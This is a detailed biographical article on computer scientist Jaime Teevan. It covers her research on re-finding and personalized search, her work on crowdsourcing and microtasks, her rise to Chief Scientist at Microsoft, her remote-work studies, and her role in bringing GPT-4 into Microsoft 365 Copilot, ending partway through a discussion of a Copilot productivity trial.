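# Jaime Teevan: from search research at MIT to Chief Scientist at Microsoft

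## How did Jaime Teevan come to study search?

Jaime Teevan (born 1976) is an American computer scientist and the Chief Scientist of Microsoft. She became known for her research on how people search, especially for things they have already seen, and later studied how software can help people get their work done. The dates below through 2016 come from a curriculum vitae that Teevan wrote around the end of that year. Later dates come from Yale Scientific's 2019 profile, *Jaime Teevan (TD ’98)*, and MIT Technology Review's 2026 speaker biography, *Jaime Teevan*.

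- 1997–1999: intern, then software engineer at Infoseek, an early web search company
- 2006–2017: Microsoft Research, the company's research arm, as researcher, senior researcher (from 2012) and principal researcher (from 2015)
- From 2012: affiliate professor, at successive ranks, at the University of Washington Information School
- 2017–2018: technical advisor to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive
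- From 2018: chief scientist for Experiences and Devices, the part of Microsoft that makes Windows, Office and Teams
- By 2026: Chief Scientist and Technical Fellow (a senior rank for technical staff) at Microsoft

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies how to find and rank documents that meet a person's need. Search engines are its best-known product. A neighboring field, personal information management, is the study of how people keep, organize and re-find their own files, emails and web pages. Teevan worked on re-finding, a topic in both fields, which means searching for something one has already seen. A page on her doctoral project from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, gives the example of a person who found several good GPS devices last week by searching for "GPS" and now wants to find the same ones again. Researchers can study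 such behavior in a query log, a search company's record of what people typed and when, which results they clicked and where those results ranked. A log covers thousands of real searches but doesn't record why people made them.

### Yale and Infoseek

Teevan went to Yale to study physics and switched after her first programming course, in her second year. She took a B.S. in computer science in May 1998. (Yale Scientific gives her class as 1998 in one place and 1999 in another; her curriculum vitae and the title page of her doctoral thesis both have 1998.)

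In the summer of 1997, before her final year, Teevan interned at Infoseek. According to MIT Technology Review's *Jaime Teevan* (2009), a profile for the magazine's list of young innovators, the chief technology officer, William Chang, gave her some research to read and let her choose her own project, as long as it was fun. She devised ways to judge the quality of links, wrote the code herself, and once took the search engine down for a couple of hours.

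Her senior thesis at Yale, "Automatically Creating High Quality Internet Directories", which Gregory Hager supervised, grew out of that summer. At the time, people who wanted good pages on a broad topic usually went to Yahoo, where staff sorted websites into topic pages by hand. Teevan wanted a program to do the sorting, using the words people choose to describe a page when they link to it. A program can collect all the links to a page and count how many separate pages use the same term in those links. If many do, the page probably belongs under that term.

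Suppose four websites link to page P. A hobbyist's link reads "beekeeping for beginners", a county club's reads "beekeeping advice", a school's reads "the beekeeping site we used", and the fourth reads "click here". Three of the links use the word "beekeeping", so a program with a threshold of three files P under Beekeeping, even if the word never appears on P itself. The program leaves out page Q, which repeats "beekeeping" forty times in its own text, because only one outside link uses the word, and other people's descriptions of a page count for more than the page's own.

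Others had the same idea at about the same time. *Automatic resource compilation by analyzing hyperlink structure and associated text* (1998), from IBM's CLEVER project, describes a program that compiled topic lists from links and the text around them. In a user study, its lists did relatively well against lists people had compiled for Yahoo and Infoseek. By her own account, Teevan's thesis was bought by Infoseek. She joined the company after graduation to build the method into its product, and became lead engineer for the navigation software for its websites.

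### MIT: the list that will not stay still

She then went to graduate school at MIT, with a National Science Foundation fellowship from 1999 to 2003. David Karger supervised both of her theses. The first, for a master's degree in June 2001, was "Improving Information Retrieval with Textual Analysis: Bayesian Models and Beyond". Bayesian models revise a probability, here the chance that a document is relevant, as evidence comes in. She was already approaching the subject of the second thesis in September 2000, when she wrote a short report on how to display groups of documents that keep changing. By December 2003 she had a thesis proposal for a "Re-Search Engine".

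Teevan submitted her doctoral thesis on October 13, 2006, and the degree dates from early 2007, though sources differ slightly on the date. The thesis's title page has February 2007, her curriculum vitae has January 2007, and MIT Club of Northern California's *Jaime Teevan PhD '06, FTO '03, SM '01* has 2006. The title page names the degree as Doctor of Philosophy in Computer Science and Engineering. Constellation Research calls it a "Ph.D. in AI", perhaps partly because some of her early reports appeared in the series of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

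Jaime Teevan brought questions about how people organize their information into web search. She also helped shape the field of personal information management, editing the book *Personal Information Management* (2007) with William Jones. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft who had worked with her, told MIT Technology Review that she had almost single-handedly created the field as a student. That praise is too generous. Her own thesis reviews earlier work by Thomas Malone, who described in 1983 how some people file their papers and others pile them, and by Barreau and Nardi, who looked at computer files in 1995.

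The thesis, Teevan (2007), *Supporting Finding and Re-Finding Through Personalization*, begins with how people look for things. In a diary study of searches in email, files and the web, people usually moved toward their target in small steps, using what they remembered. They seldom jumped straight to it with a precise query, even when they knew exactly what they wanted. Teevan called the first approach orienteering and the second teleporting. For example, a man called Jim wanted a professor's office number. He had once seen it on her web page and knew that she worked in Harvard's mathematics department, so he retraced his path to the page. Orienteering of this kind depends on things being where the searcher left them.

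Search results can change when someone repeats a search. Teevan's running example is Connie, a patient who searches for "breast cancer treatments", skips the first few results, and finds a useful overview in fourth place. Months later her chemotherapy stops working and she repeats the search. A personalized engine, which ranks results by what it knows about her, now moves the overview to first place, drops a page on alternative medicine, and adds one on a new hormone therapy. The new list is better by any ordinary measure, but Connie remembers the overview being further down and looks for it there. If the engine saved the old list and showed it again, she would find the overview but miss the hormone therapy.

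### What the Yahoo logs showed

The difficulty matters only if people often repeat searches. To find out whether they do, Teevan, Adar and colleagues examined 13,060 queries that 114 anonymous Yahoo users made between August 2004 and July 2005 (*Information Re-Retrieval*, 2007). The logs did not record what users intended, so the researchers counted a query as re-finding if it led to a click on a result that the same user had also clicked after another search, whether or not the wording matched. They counted identical queries within thirty minutes of each other as one, because most of those came from page refreshes and the back button.

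By this measure, 39% of the queries were re-finding, which the paper's summary rounds to "as many as 40%". A third of all queries repeated, word for word, one the same user had typed at another time, while only 7% came from more than one user. Almost a quarter were what the team called navigational, meaning that the same words were followed every time by a click on the same single page, as when someone types a bank's name to reach the bank. Given two instances of such a query, a program could predict with about 95% accuracy which page the person would click.

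The 40% figure may be too high or too low. The sample included only people who had searched on at least four of the last ten days, which favors heavy users, and for half of them the log covers 37 days or less. The analysis mostly excluded queries without a click. The team did not filter out automated traffic, and one user, with 334 navigational queries out of 417, looked much like a robot. Some attempts at re-finding also went uncounted, because a person who tries to re-find a page and fails leaves no second click.

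The same log suggested that moving a result does harm. In repeated searches, 88% of clicks went to old results when the results people had clicked before kept their places, but only 53% did when at least one had moved. People could have been finding something better, so the team also measured how long they took to click when they did go back to an old result. The median was 6 seconds if the result had stayed in place and 26 seconds if it had moved. Part of this gap may be due to forgetting, since rankings change and memories fade over the same weeks, and a log cannot separate the two effects.

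A quarter of exactly repeated queries led to clicks on both old and new results, so simply adding a "search again" button that brings back the old list would not be enough for these searchers, who wanted both at once.

### Hiding the new among the remembered

Teevan's solution made use of how little people remember. She asked volunteers to run a search of their own choosing, then emailed them questions about it half an hour to an hour later. Of the 245 who searched, 119 gave usable answers, and 36 of those got their own query wrong. On average, the 119 could describe about one and a half results from a list of roughly ten, and the most common number was zero. They recalled 40% of the results they had clicked and 8% of the rest. They also tended to remember the first result, and when they misplaced a result, they usually remembered it as higher in the list than it had been.

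Her prototype, the Re:Search Engine, used these figures. It ran in the browser on top of an ordinary search engine and kept each person's history on their own machine. Its first step was to recognize repeated queries, which it did by adding up the weights of the words that a past query shared with the current one. Each word's weight was log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of past queries and *n* the number that contain the word, so words a person seldom typed counted for more. It ignored similar queries made moments earlier, because someone who rephrases a search right away probably wants different results.

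The program then merged the two lists. It scored each old result at each position in the list, with a high score if the person was likely to remember the result and expect it there. It scored each new result at each position by its likely relevance and the chance that anyone would look there. It then chose the ten results, and their order, that gave the highest total, with at least three old results and three new ones. If a person had clicked nothing the first time, the merged list had four old results followed by six new ones. If the person had clicked only the ninth result, the first three stayed in place and the ninth moved up to seventh, which fits people's tendency to remember results as ranked higher than they were.

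In the first test, 165 people ran a search and later saw a second list of results for the same query. Teevan asked whether it was the list they had seen before. The first list showed results 11 to 20 so that she could use the top ten to improve the second. About 33 people saw each version of the second list.

| Second list | Share who took it for the same list |
|---|---|
| Old and new, merged by Teevan's method | 81% |
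| The old list, unchanged | 69% |
| Clicked results first, the rest new | 41% |
| Four old results kept at random, the rest new | 38% |
| All new | 19% |

Participants were more likely to think the list was unchanged when they saw the merged list than when they saw the old one, though in groups of this size the difference could easily be chance. Perhaps more telling, participants who noticed a change thought the list had improved only 46% of the time, even though an independent judge preferred the new results 81% of the time.

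A list that looks familiar may still be hard to use, so a second experiment timed people as they searched. The thesis gives the number of participants as 30 in its introduction and 42 in the chapter on the experiment. The second figure is safer to use because the chapter breaks it down by age and sex. Each person did twelve set tasks, such as finding the price of a kit for making caramel apples. A day later they had the same twelve queries again. Half the tasks were to re-find the earlier answer, and the other half were to find something new, such as a caramel apple recipe with condensed milk.

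Re-finding took 39 seconds on average with the old list, 46 with the merged list and 71 with a random mixture of old and new. Finding something new took 139 seconds with an all-new list, 121 with the merged list and 154 with the random mixture. The merged list was reliably faster than the random mixture at both tasks. There was no statistically significant difference between the merged list and the old list for re-finding, or between the merged list and the all-new list for finding something new. Teevan assigned the lists at random and everyone waited about a day, so forgetting cannot explain the gap here, although it might in the Yahoo log.

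The test favored the merged list more than ordinary use would have, because Teevan made sure the list always included the page a person had to re-find. Without that step, her method would have kept the page in 77% of cases, compared with 40% for random mixing. Participants also worked on tasks she set, not their own, and she left a study of long-term use for later.

Part of the thesis came from Teevan's internship at Microsoft Research, where she worked with Horvitz and Susan Dumais on using a person's own files and emails to rank search results. They published a paper on this work in 2005. Dumais sat on her thesis committee, and Teevan joined Microsoft Research as a researcher in 2006.

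## What did her research at Microsoft find, and how was it recognized?

Teevan's thesis was about people who search for the same thing more than once. Her work with Dumais and Horvitz started from a different problem, which is that two people can type the same words and want different results. In 2005, a search for "IR" returned share prices for the Ingersoll-Rand company, pages in Farsi from Iran (whose web addresses end in .ir), explanations of infrared light, and a few pages on information retrieval, though hardly anyone wanted all four.

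### Ranking by what is on your own computer

*Personalizing Search via Automated Analysis of Interests and Activities* (Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, 2005), the paper from her internship, describes a program that guessed which meaning a person had in mind by using an index of the documents, emails, calendar entries and web pages they had created or opened. The program took the top fifty results from an ordinary search engine and moved up those whose wording resembled the index. People didn't have to fill in a form about their interests, which they seldom bother to do.

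The team adapted BM25, a standard method of scoring documents by the words they contain. Each word gets a weight *w*:

*w* = log [ (*r* + 0.5)(*N* − *n* + 0.5) / ((*n* + 0.5)(*R* − *r* + 0.5)) ]

*R* is the number of items in the personal index, and *r* is how many of them contain the word. *N* is the number of documents in the wider collection, and *n* is how many of those contain the word. The 0.5s prevent division by zero. Roughly, a word has a positive weight if it is more common in the person's files than in the wider collection, and a negative weight if it is rarer. A result's score is the sum of the weights of its words, counting every occurrence.

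BM25 already had a way to use documents that a person marks as relevant, but it assumes that those documents belong to the collection, and private email isn't on the web. The team therefore added the personal items to the totals, replacing *N* with *N* + *R* and *n* with *n* + *r*, which simplified the old formula to the one above.

In principle the wider collection is the whole web, which a program on someone's own machine can't count. The best substitute was also the cheapest: the titles and short extracts on the results page. Suppose a researcher in information retrieval searches for "IR", the engine returns 50 results, and 200 items on the researcher's computer mention "IR". With natural logarithms, the weights might look like this:

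| Word | Results that contain it (of 50) | Personal items that contain it (of 200) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| stock | 10 | 10 | −1.5 |
| infrared | 15 | 2 | −3.5 |
| retrieval | 5 | 120 | 2.5 |

If only these words count, a page about Ingersoll-Rand's shares that contains "stock" once scores −1.5, a page about infrared light that contains "infrared" once scores −3.5, and a conference home page that contains "retrieval" twice scores 5.0. If the engine had listed them in that order, the program would move the conference page from third place to first. On a chemist's computer, the infrared page would probably rank first.

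Fifteen Microsoft employees tested the method on 131 queries. They saw the top fifty results in random order and rated each one as highly relevant, relevant or not relevant to them personally. The team scored each ranking by normalized discounted cumulative gain. This measure gives two points for a highly relevant result and one for a relevant result, and reduces the points for results further down the list. It then scales the total so that the best possible order scores 1.

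The personalized order scored 0.46, well below the search engine's 0.56, probably because engines also use the links between pages. Merging the two lists raised the score to 0.58, a small but statistically significant gain, but no single version of the method beat the engine consistently.

The richest profile, the full index, worked better than recent items alone or web pages alone. A list of past queries worked no better than no profile at all. The most useful data was also the most private, and few people would want to send a search company an index of their email. Teevan and colleagues said the profile could stay on the user's machine, where the program would reorder the results after they arrived.

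This is a good answer for the email, though the search company still receives every query. Dumais (2012) acknowledged in *Putting Context into Search and Search into Context* that a profile on one machine is hard to move to another and can't draw on what other people do.

### What a shared list loses

In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2009) defined a measure of how much personalization could help if it worked perfectly. They collected people's ratings of the same search results and worked out the best order for each person, then the best single order for the whole group. The potential for personalization is the difference in score between the individual orders and the group order.

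In one example, two people rated ten results for "slr digital camera". The search engine's order scored 0.38 on average, and the best shared order for the pair scored 0.97. Each person's own best order scores 1 by definition, so sharing a list lowered the score by only 0.03, and the rest of the loss came from the engine's ordering. The loss from sharing grows as more people join the group.

People disagreed even when they seemed to want the same thing. Three participants searched for "Microsoft" and said in nearly identical words that they wanted information about the company. Of the 40 results, 26 were relevant to at least one participant, but two or more participants gave the same rating to only six of those 26. The company's home page was the only page all three rated the same. Asking people to describe their needs more fully would probably not have helped much.

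Dumais estimated that the best shared list could improve on the engine's ranking by 46%, and individual lists by 70%. *Beyond the Commons* (2005), an earlier and smaller study by Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz, reported 23% and 38%. Both pairs of figures are upper limits because they assume an engine that knows every rating in advance. In both studies, more than half of the possible improvement would come from a better shared list, without personalization.

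The actual gains were much smaller. On a larger set of 699 queries, Teevan and colleagues raised the score from 0.57 to 0.59 by combining the engine's ranking with people's files and browsing history. They also gave 170 Microsoft employees a browser add-on that showed three results in a box above the ordinary list. Over five weeks, people clicked in the box on 5.5% of queries when the results were personalized and on 4.3% when they were ordinary web results.

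That is 28% more clicks, but personalization may not fully explain the difference. The program showed ordinary results in the box for 5% of queries as a control, and the team pooled these with another 31% of queries that matched too little in the person's files to personalize. People may click more readily when they search for something familiar.

### Did she build Bing's first personalized search?

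In her curriculum vitae, Teevan writes that she "shipped Bing's first personalized search algorithm". Later biographies use stronger verbs, "developing" at the University of Washington Information School and "invented" in MIT Technology Review's 2026 speaker biography. MIT Alumni Association's *Alumna Uses "Slow Search" to Get Better Results* credits her only with helping to add personalized search to Bing. Such biographies usually rely on what the person or the employer supplies, so they don't confirm one another.

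The algorithm is probably not the one from 2005. In its 2009 profile, MIT Technology Review reported that her programs had yet to be released commercially, although she met regularly with Bing's developers. *Understanding and Predicting Personal Navigation* (Teevan, Liebling and Geetha, 2011) describes a much simpler method that fits better. It deals with the repeated searches that Teevan had found in the Yahoo logs. The method uses the last two times a person typed exactly the same query and clicked on something. If both searches led to a single click on the same result, it predicts that the person will click that result again.

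In Bing's logs, this rule made a prediction for about 15% of queries without interpreting what they meant, and about 94% of those predictions were right. Of the people who searched for "lottery" to reach a particular site, 41% went to lottery.com, and most of the rest went to a state lottery site, such as Michigan's or Illinois's. A ranking based on everyone's clicks would put lottery.com first for all of them.

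On February 10, 2011, the same week Teevan presented the paper in Hong Kong, Bing's *Making search yours* (2011) announced a feature that worked in much the same way. Its example was the query "acs", which some people use to find the American Chemical Society and others use to find the American Cancer Society. If someone seemed to be trying to re-find a site, Bing moved that site to the top. The announcement, by Aidan Crook and Sanaz Ahari of Bing, doesn't mention Teevan. A day earlier, in MIT Technology Review's *Making Bad Search Results History* (2011), the researchers said they didn't know whether Microsoft would use their work in Bing.

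Two further sources connect her to the feature. She and three colleagues applied for a patent on "Personalized Navigation Using a Search Engine" in May 2010, nine months before the launch. Dumais (2016), in *The Potential for Personalization in Web Search*, reported that a live test of personal navigation had "confirmed benefits", and listed Bing's announcement among the references for her talk. Dumais is a close collaborator of Teevan's, so her account isn't independent, but the claim is very likely true in substance. Still, saying Teevan "invented" the feature gives too little credit to her co-authors and the engineers who built it.

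The word "first" is fair with a qualification. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Now Using Location & Previous Search History To Personalize Results* (2011) called the announcement Bing's first real venture into personalizing the actual results, and added that Google had done so for years. Bing began tailoring results by location the same day.

According to Teevan and colleagues, moving the predicted page to the top would have made a difference in only about one or two searches in a hundred, because about 85% of clicks on these personal queries already went to the first result. The method also lacked the privacy protection of the 2005 work. It used Bing's own logs, which tied each person's searches to an anonymous number in a browser cookie, so the search company held the history.

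### Slow search

Search companies work hard to answer within a fraction of a second. In *Slow Search: Information Retrieval without Time Constraints* (2013), Teevan and four colleagues asked what a search engine could do if it took longer. They concluded from search logs and surveys that speed matters, but that in many situations people care more about the quality of the results. Someone researching an illness or planning a long trip may be searching for days anyway.

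An ordinary search engine finds pages and leaves the searcher to judge their value, notice where they contradict each other, and fit them into a larger task. Given minutes or hours, an engine could do part of that work, or people could help. Teevan was particularly interested in having people help. Her second book, *Collaborative Web Search* (2010), with Meredith Ringel Morris, is about people who search together. In her talks on slow search, she also proposed getting help from strangers through crowdsourcing, which means giving small pieces of work to many people online.

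In *Using the Crowd to Improve Search Result Ranking and the Search Experience* (2016), Kim, Collins-Thompson and Teevan found that online workers could make a list of results more precise by filtering it, but that the gain was unlikely to justify the time and money. Workers seemed more useful for interpreting a complicated question or digesting the results.

The search methods above need a history of what someone has read or clicked, which doesn't exist for many tasks. Dumais described two ways that she, Teevan and others had tried to personalize without one, using crowd workers. In "grokking", workers see a few examples of a person's taste and guess what else the person would like. In "matching", workers give their own opinions, and the system uses the opinions of workers whose taste resembles the person's.

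Both methods produced less error than picking workers at random. For salt shakers, grokking reduced the error by about a third and matching by 13%. For restaurant food in Boston, matching reduced it by 22% and grokking by only 9%. Grokking needs fewer workers, but complicated preferences are hard to convey in a few examples.

Teevan also says she was responsible for the approach behind Bing Distill, a project in which a community wrote content for Bing's results pages. She says the project helped over 50 million people, but this figure has no outside confirmation.

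### Microtasks, for a crowd or for oneself

Crowdsourcing a large task requires dividing it into microtasks, pieces small enough to do in seconds or minutes. Teevan came to think that dividing work this way might be useful even without a crowd. In *Selfsourcing Personal Tasks* (2014), she, Daniel Liebling and Walter Lasecki proposed that people break up their own large tasks and do the pieces themselves. Their example was a collection of thousands of unsorted photographs. Few people have a free weekend to organize them, but a person waiting for a bus could decide whether two pictures belong together. Selfsourcing also suits tasks that strangers couldn't do, such as identifying the people in the pictures.

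In *Break It Down: A Comparison of Macro- and Microtasks* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues examined whether work done in small pieces adds up to good work. They compared whole arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same tasks broken into pieces. Adding up a column of numbers, for instance, can be one task or a series of small additions.

Doing the tasks in pieces took longer overall, but people made fewer mistakes, found the work easier, and seemed to cope better with interruptions. Someone with a quiet hour would finish sooner by doing the whole task at once, but splitting it up could help someone who has only six scattered ten-minute gaps and might otherwise not start. The three tasks were easy to divide because each has clear parts and a correct answer.

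Writing is harder to divide, because a paragraph depends on what comes before and after it. Teevan, Shamsi Iqbal and Curtis von Veh tried to divide it in *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (2016). Their system, MicroWriter, split a report into three kinds of small job: coming up with ideas, labeling the ideas to group them, and turning each group into a paragraph. Six groups of co-workers, totaling 19 people, sat together and used it to write about a goal they shared at work. Earlier systems had given such jobs to strangers, but these writers knew the subject and cared about the outcome. The study showed that a group could produce a report this way, but it was too small to show that the reports were better, and it didn't compare them with reports written the ordinary way.

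By the end of 2016, Teevan was leading what she called the microproductivity team at Microsoft Research, and she credited herself in her curriculum vitae with introducing microproductivity into Office applications.

### Honors

Teevan's early awards were mainly for search. MIT Technology Review put her on its 2009 TR35 list of innovators under 35 for using personal information to improve search results. In 2014 she received the Borg Early Career Award from the Computing Research Association's committee on women in computing, which recognizes research combined with service to the profession, especially on behalf of women. In 2016 she received the British Computer Society's Karen Spärck Jones Award, which is for experimental research in information retrieval or language processing. The University of Washington Information School also lists a Test of Time award from SIGIR, the information retrieval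 group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), but doesn't name the paper. The award was most likely for her 2005 paper with Dumais and Horvitz, since it goes to older papers from SIGIR's own conference that have had a lasting influence, and her curriculum vitae of late 2016 doesn't list the award. Her other honors are for her work as a whole. She joined the academies of SIGIR and of CHI, ACM's human-computer interaction group, in 2022, and she is an ACM Fellow, the association's highest grade of membership.

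## How did she go from researcher to Chief Scientist?

In May 2017 Teevan still led the microproductivity team at Microsoft Research, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2017), whose board she joined that July. Later that year she moved to the office of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, though the month is uncertain. On November 28, the company's research podcast still introduced her as a principal researcher, but it may have recorded the interview some weeks earlier.

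In that interview, Microsoft Research's *Snippets from the Revolution* (2017), Teevan compared office work with a factory. A robot can take over screwing in a bolt once someone has separated that job from everything around it. She thought software could take over the dull parts of office work in the same way, by watching people do them and learning how. But she said nobody yet knew how to help people use computers that are often wrong. People manage with search engines because they know some links will be useless, whereas a doctor who asks a program for a diagnosis may simply believe the answer.

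### A year with Satya Nadella

A technical advisor to the chief executive of a large technology company usually spends a year or two sitting in on meetings, preparing briefings and looking into technical questions that affect several divisions. The advisor seldom runs a product but often moves on to a senior post.

Teevan told Yale Scientific that the job was "a transition to thinking about Microsoft the company". Microsoft helps organizations be more productive, which she said she had understood only as a researcher. Her experiments had mostly measured one person doing one task, such as finding a web page again or adding up a column of numbers. A company that buys Office for 10,000 people wants to know whether whole departments get more done, which is much harder to measure.

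### Chief scientist of what?

In 2018 she became chief scientist for Experiences and Devices, the division that made Windows, Office, Teams, Surface computers and the voice assistant Cortana. She later said on Microsoft's podcast *WorkLab* that Nadella asked her to take the job because he knew a big disruption was coming and the company would have to think differently about how computers help people.

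She told this story after Microsoft had released its AI assistant, so hindsight may have influenced how she told it. In 2019, when Yale Scientific asked about the biggest technological change of her career, she named the move to cloud services, which let researchers study people's behavior on a larger scale. Whatever Nadella expected, she seems to have focused in those years on the future of work in general.

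Microsoft's page for the podcast calls her the company's "first chief scientist" from 2018, but that is her present title, and the post she held then was narrower. The University of Washington Information School still lists the older title, which includes the name of her division, Experiences and Devices. The shorter title came into use gradually. In September 2021 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, called her Microsoft's chief scientist but placed her in that division in the same item. A year later it left out the division. These accounts don't mention a second appointment, so her title probably broadened as her work did.

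Teevan's post is separate from the similarly named one held by Eric Horvitz, her co-author on the early search papers. The Org's *Eric Horvitz* lists him as Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer. Broadly, Horvitz deals with scientific questions across the company and the effects of technology on society, while Teevan works on the products people use in their jobs.

Her description of her job has shifted toward those products. In a pandemic-era article listed on Microsoft's *News & features*, she said her job was to use science to inform how the company thinks about the future of work. On the podcast, she said it was "to drive research-backed innovation in our core products".

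Microsoft also promoted her twice in these years. In September 2021 she became a corporate vice president, which made her an officer of the company. She wrote on LinkedIn that the announcement had at first made her feel "strangely, ridiculously uncomfortable". She most likely became a Technical Fellow in 2022, because GeekWire didn't mention that rank when it reported the 2021 promotion but used it when she spoke at its conference on October 6, 2022.

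### Studying remote work

When the pandemic sent office workers home in 2020, groups across Microsoft began to study how their work was changing. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this because Teams was one of the main programs people now used to meet. Teevan led the New Future of Work initiative, which brought these researchers together with others from LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Microsoft says the initiative aims to understand the effects of remote work and find ways to support new working practices. Its list of Teevan's papers includes a January 2021 technical report with 24 authors, Teevan first, which is probably the initiative's first report.

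In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Teevan and colleagues (2021) studied 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States, using records of their emails, calendars, instant messages, calls and weekly working hours. The data ran from December 2019 to June 2020, according to Scimex's *How has working from home changed the workplace?*, so it covered the months before and after the company sent its staff home.

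The pandemic also closed schools and put people under stress, so comparing employees before and after it began would have been misleading. But some employees already worked remotely and continued to do so through the same months. Suppose that time on calls falls by three hours a week among people who moved home and by one hour among those already there. The pandemic in general would then explain one hour, and the move the other two. Employees also differed in how many of their colleagues had already been remote, so the team could estimate the effect of colleagues moving home as well.

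Company-wide remote work made the network of who worked with whom more static, with fewer links between different parts of the company. TechSpot reported that people spent about 25% less time working with other groups. They also talked less in real time, including in scheduled meetings, and relied more on messages the other person could answer later. Yang and colleagues thought this might make it harder for new information to spread.

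The study measured who communicated with whom and for how long, but not whether anyone had fewer good ideas or did worse work. Its data come from one software company in the first months of an emergency, when few people had settled into working from home. Those who were remote before the pandemic may also have differed from their colleagues in ways that affected how they responded to it. Still, the comparison group makes this stronger evidence than most of what companies had to go on in 2021.

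In her 2022 talk at GeekWire's conference, Teevan was more positive about remote work. She said that on nearly every measure Microsoft had studied, the shift hadn't hurt productivity and had sometimes helped. Both this and the 2021 result can be true, because people may finish their own tasks just as quickly while losing touch with other departments, and the harm from that could take years to appear.

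She also described a disagreement between managers and staff. In a Microsoft survey, 87% of employees thought they were productive, while 85% of leaders lacked confidence that employees were. In the survey report, Microsoft said that meetings had increased by 153% since the start of the pandemic. Yang and colleagues had found fewer hours of scheduled meetings, but their data ended in June 2020, and more meetings don't necessarily take more time if they are short.

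Teevan told managers to look at results instead of activity, and called tracking employees' activity "dumb science". A manager who counted emails and meetings would conclude that people were working harder than ever, without learning whether the work was useful. This also matters for her later work, because the main trial of Microsoft's AI assistant mostly measured activity.

### From GPT-4 to Copilot

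Teevan was still skeptical of generative AI when she met Nadella and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to try GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI hadn't yet released. A large language model is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. MIT Sloan's *Want to make the most of generative AI?* reported her account of the meeting from a 2024 talk. She said it took place about a year and a half earlier, so it was probably in the autumn of 2022.

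Teevan knew how to make language models fail, but GPT-4 impressed her because it kept track of the conversation and handled ambiguous requests and conflicting instructions well. On her short drive home, she pulled over and screamed because she hadn't expected to see anything like it in her lifetime.

Microsoft then worked quickly to put the model into its office software. According to Teevan, the company also needed enough computing power to run the model continuously, a secure way to handle sensitive data, and a place for it in the programs people already used for work. On March 16, 2023, Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs.

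Copilot adds context to a user's question before the language model answers it, which engineers call grounding. For example, a model on its own can't answer "What did we decide about the Leeds office?" Copilot searches the emails, documents and meeting transcripts that the user has permission to see, then adds the relevant passages and the conversation so far to the question. The model uses all of this to write an answer. On *WorkLab*, Teevan said the added context is at least as important as the model.

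Like her 2005 search program, Copilot draws on a person's own files and emails. The earlier program only reordered a list, and the user could still see every result. Because Copilot writes a single answer, people are more exposed to the problem she described in 2017, that software is sometimes wrong. The 2005 program's index could also stay on the user's computer, while Copilot handles its material on Microsoft's servers.

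On the podcast, Teevan gave a different account of Copilot's origins, saying that her research on using AI to guide people's attention from one thing to the next is "at the core of Copilot". Her account fits some features better than others. A person who joins a meeting late can ask Copilot what has happened so far, which is much like giving someone the context for a microtask. Copilot's ability to draft a new document from a short request owes more to the language model.

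### Did she lead its creation?

MIT Technology Review says in its 2026 speaker biography that she "led the creation of M365 Copilot by integrating AI into Microsoft products". Shutterstock, a stock-photo company where she is a director, says in her board biography that she "spearheaded the creation". Microsoft describes her role more modestly on a page about its experts on work, where it says she is responsible for research-backed innovation in its core products, including Copilot.

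An earlier account is more specific about what Teevan did and when. Hazenbush (2023), in *Time100 AI List Features CRA Board Member Jaime Teevan*, wrote in October 2023 that Teevan had spent the past year leading the integration of GPT-4 into Microsoft's core products, including Word, Excel and Outlook. That timing agrees with Teevan's own story of the meeting with Altman. Hazenbush worked for CRA and was writing about a member of its board, so this isn't independent evidence either.

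It is probably the best description of what she did. OpenAI made the model, and the features in each program needed large engineering teams with their own managers. "Led the creation" is defensible as a description of the early work of bringing GPT-4 into the office programs, but it gives her too much credit if it means the whole product.

Hazenbush's article marked Teevan's place on *TIME* magazine's first list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Jacobs (2023) introduced the list in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* on September 7, 2023, six months after Copilot's announcement.

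### Did Copilot save people time?

In 2023, Microsoft published *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts to Productivity*, a report on its new tools by Alexia Cambon, Teevan and twenty co-authors. In her 2024 talk, Teevan said people felt more efficient and were enjoying work more. MIT Sloan summarized Microsoft's research as showing that people worked faster and that the quality of their work stayed fairly consistent.

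Studies of this kind mostly give people a set task in a controlled setting, often a task that suits the AI. In an ordinary job, people have to discover for themselves where AI helps, and it may be no use for much of their day. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested Copilot in ordinary jobs, with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Teevan did not co-write it.

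At the time, each firm could buy only 300 Copilot licenses. The firms recruited at least twice as many workers as they had licenses for the trial, and a random draw decided who got one. For six months the researchers tracked both groups using data that Microsoft's programs record, such as when someone opens an email or edits a document, but they couldn't see what anyone wrote.

Over 90% of people with a license tried Copilot at least once, but the average worker used it in only 41% of the weeks. The researchers therefore estimated both the average effect of having a license, whether or not the person used it, and the effect on regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

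The researchers estimated the effect for regular users by dividing the average effect by the extra share of people who became regular users because they had a license. For email, the average saving was 1.3 hours a week and the estimate for regular users was 3.6 hours, which implies an extra share of about 36%. The method assumes that people who used Copilot less often gained nothing. If they gained a little, the figure for regular users is somewhat too high.

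| Measure | Average before the trial | Effect of having a license | Effect on regular users | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours per week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 | Yes |
| Teams meetings, hours per week | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 | No |
| Hours from start to finish of a document | 187 | −5 | −10 | No |
| The same, for documents with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 | Yes |
| The same, for documents with one author | 158 | +1 | +1 | No |

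The email result is the clearest. Regular users spent 31% less time on email and answered about as many conversations as before. They also gained almost four hours a week of what the researchers called concentration time, meaning stretches of at least half an hour in the working day without email. This measure tends to rise when email time falls, so the gain isn't a separate benefit.

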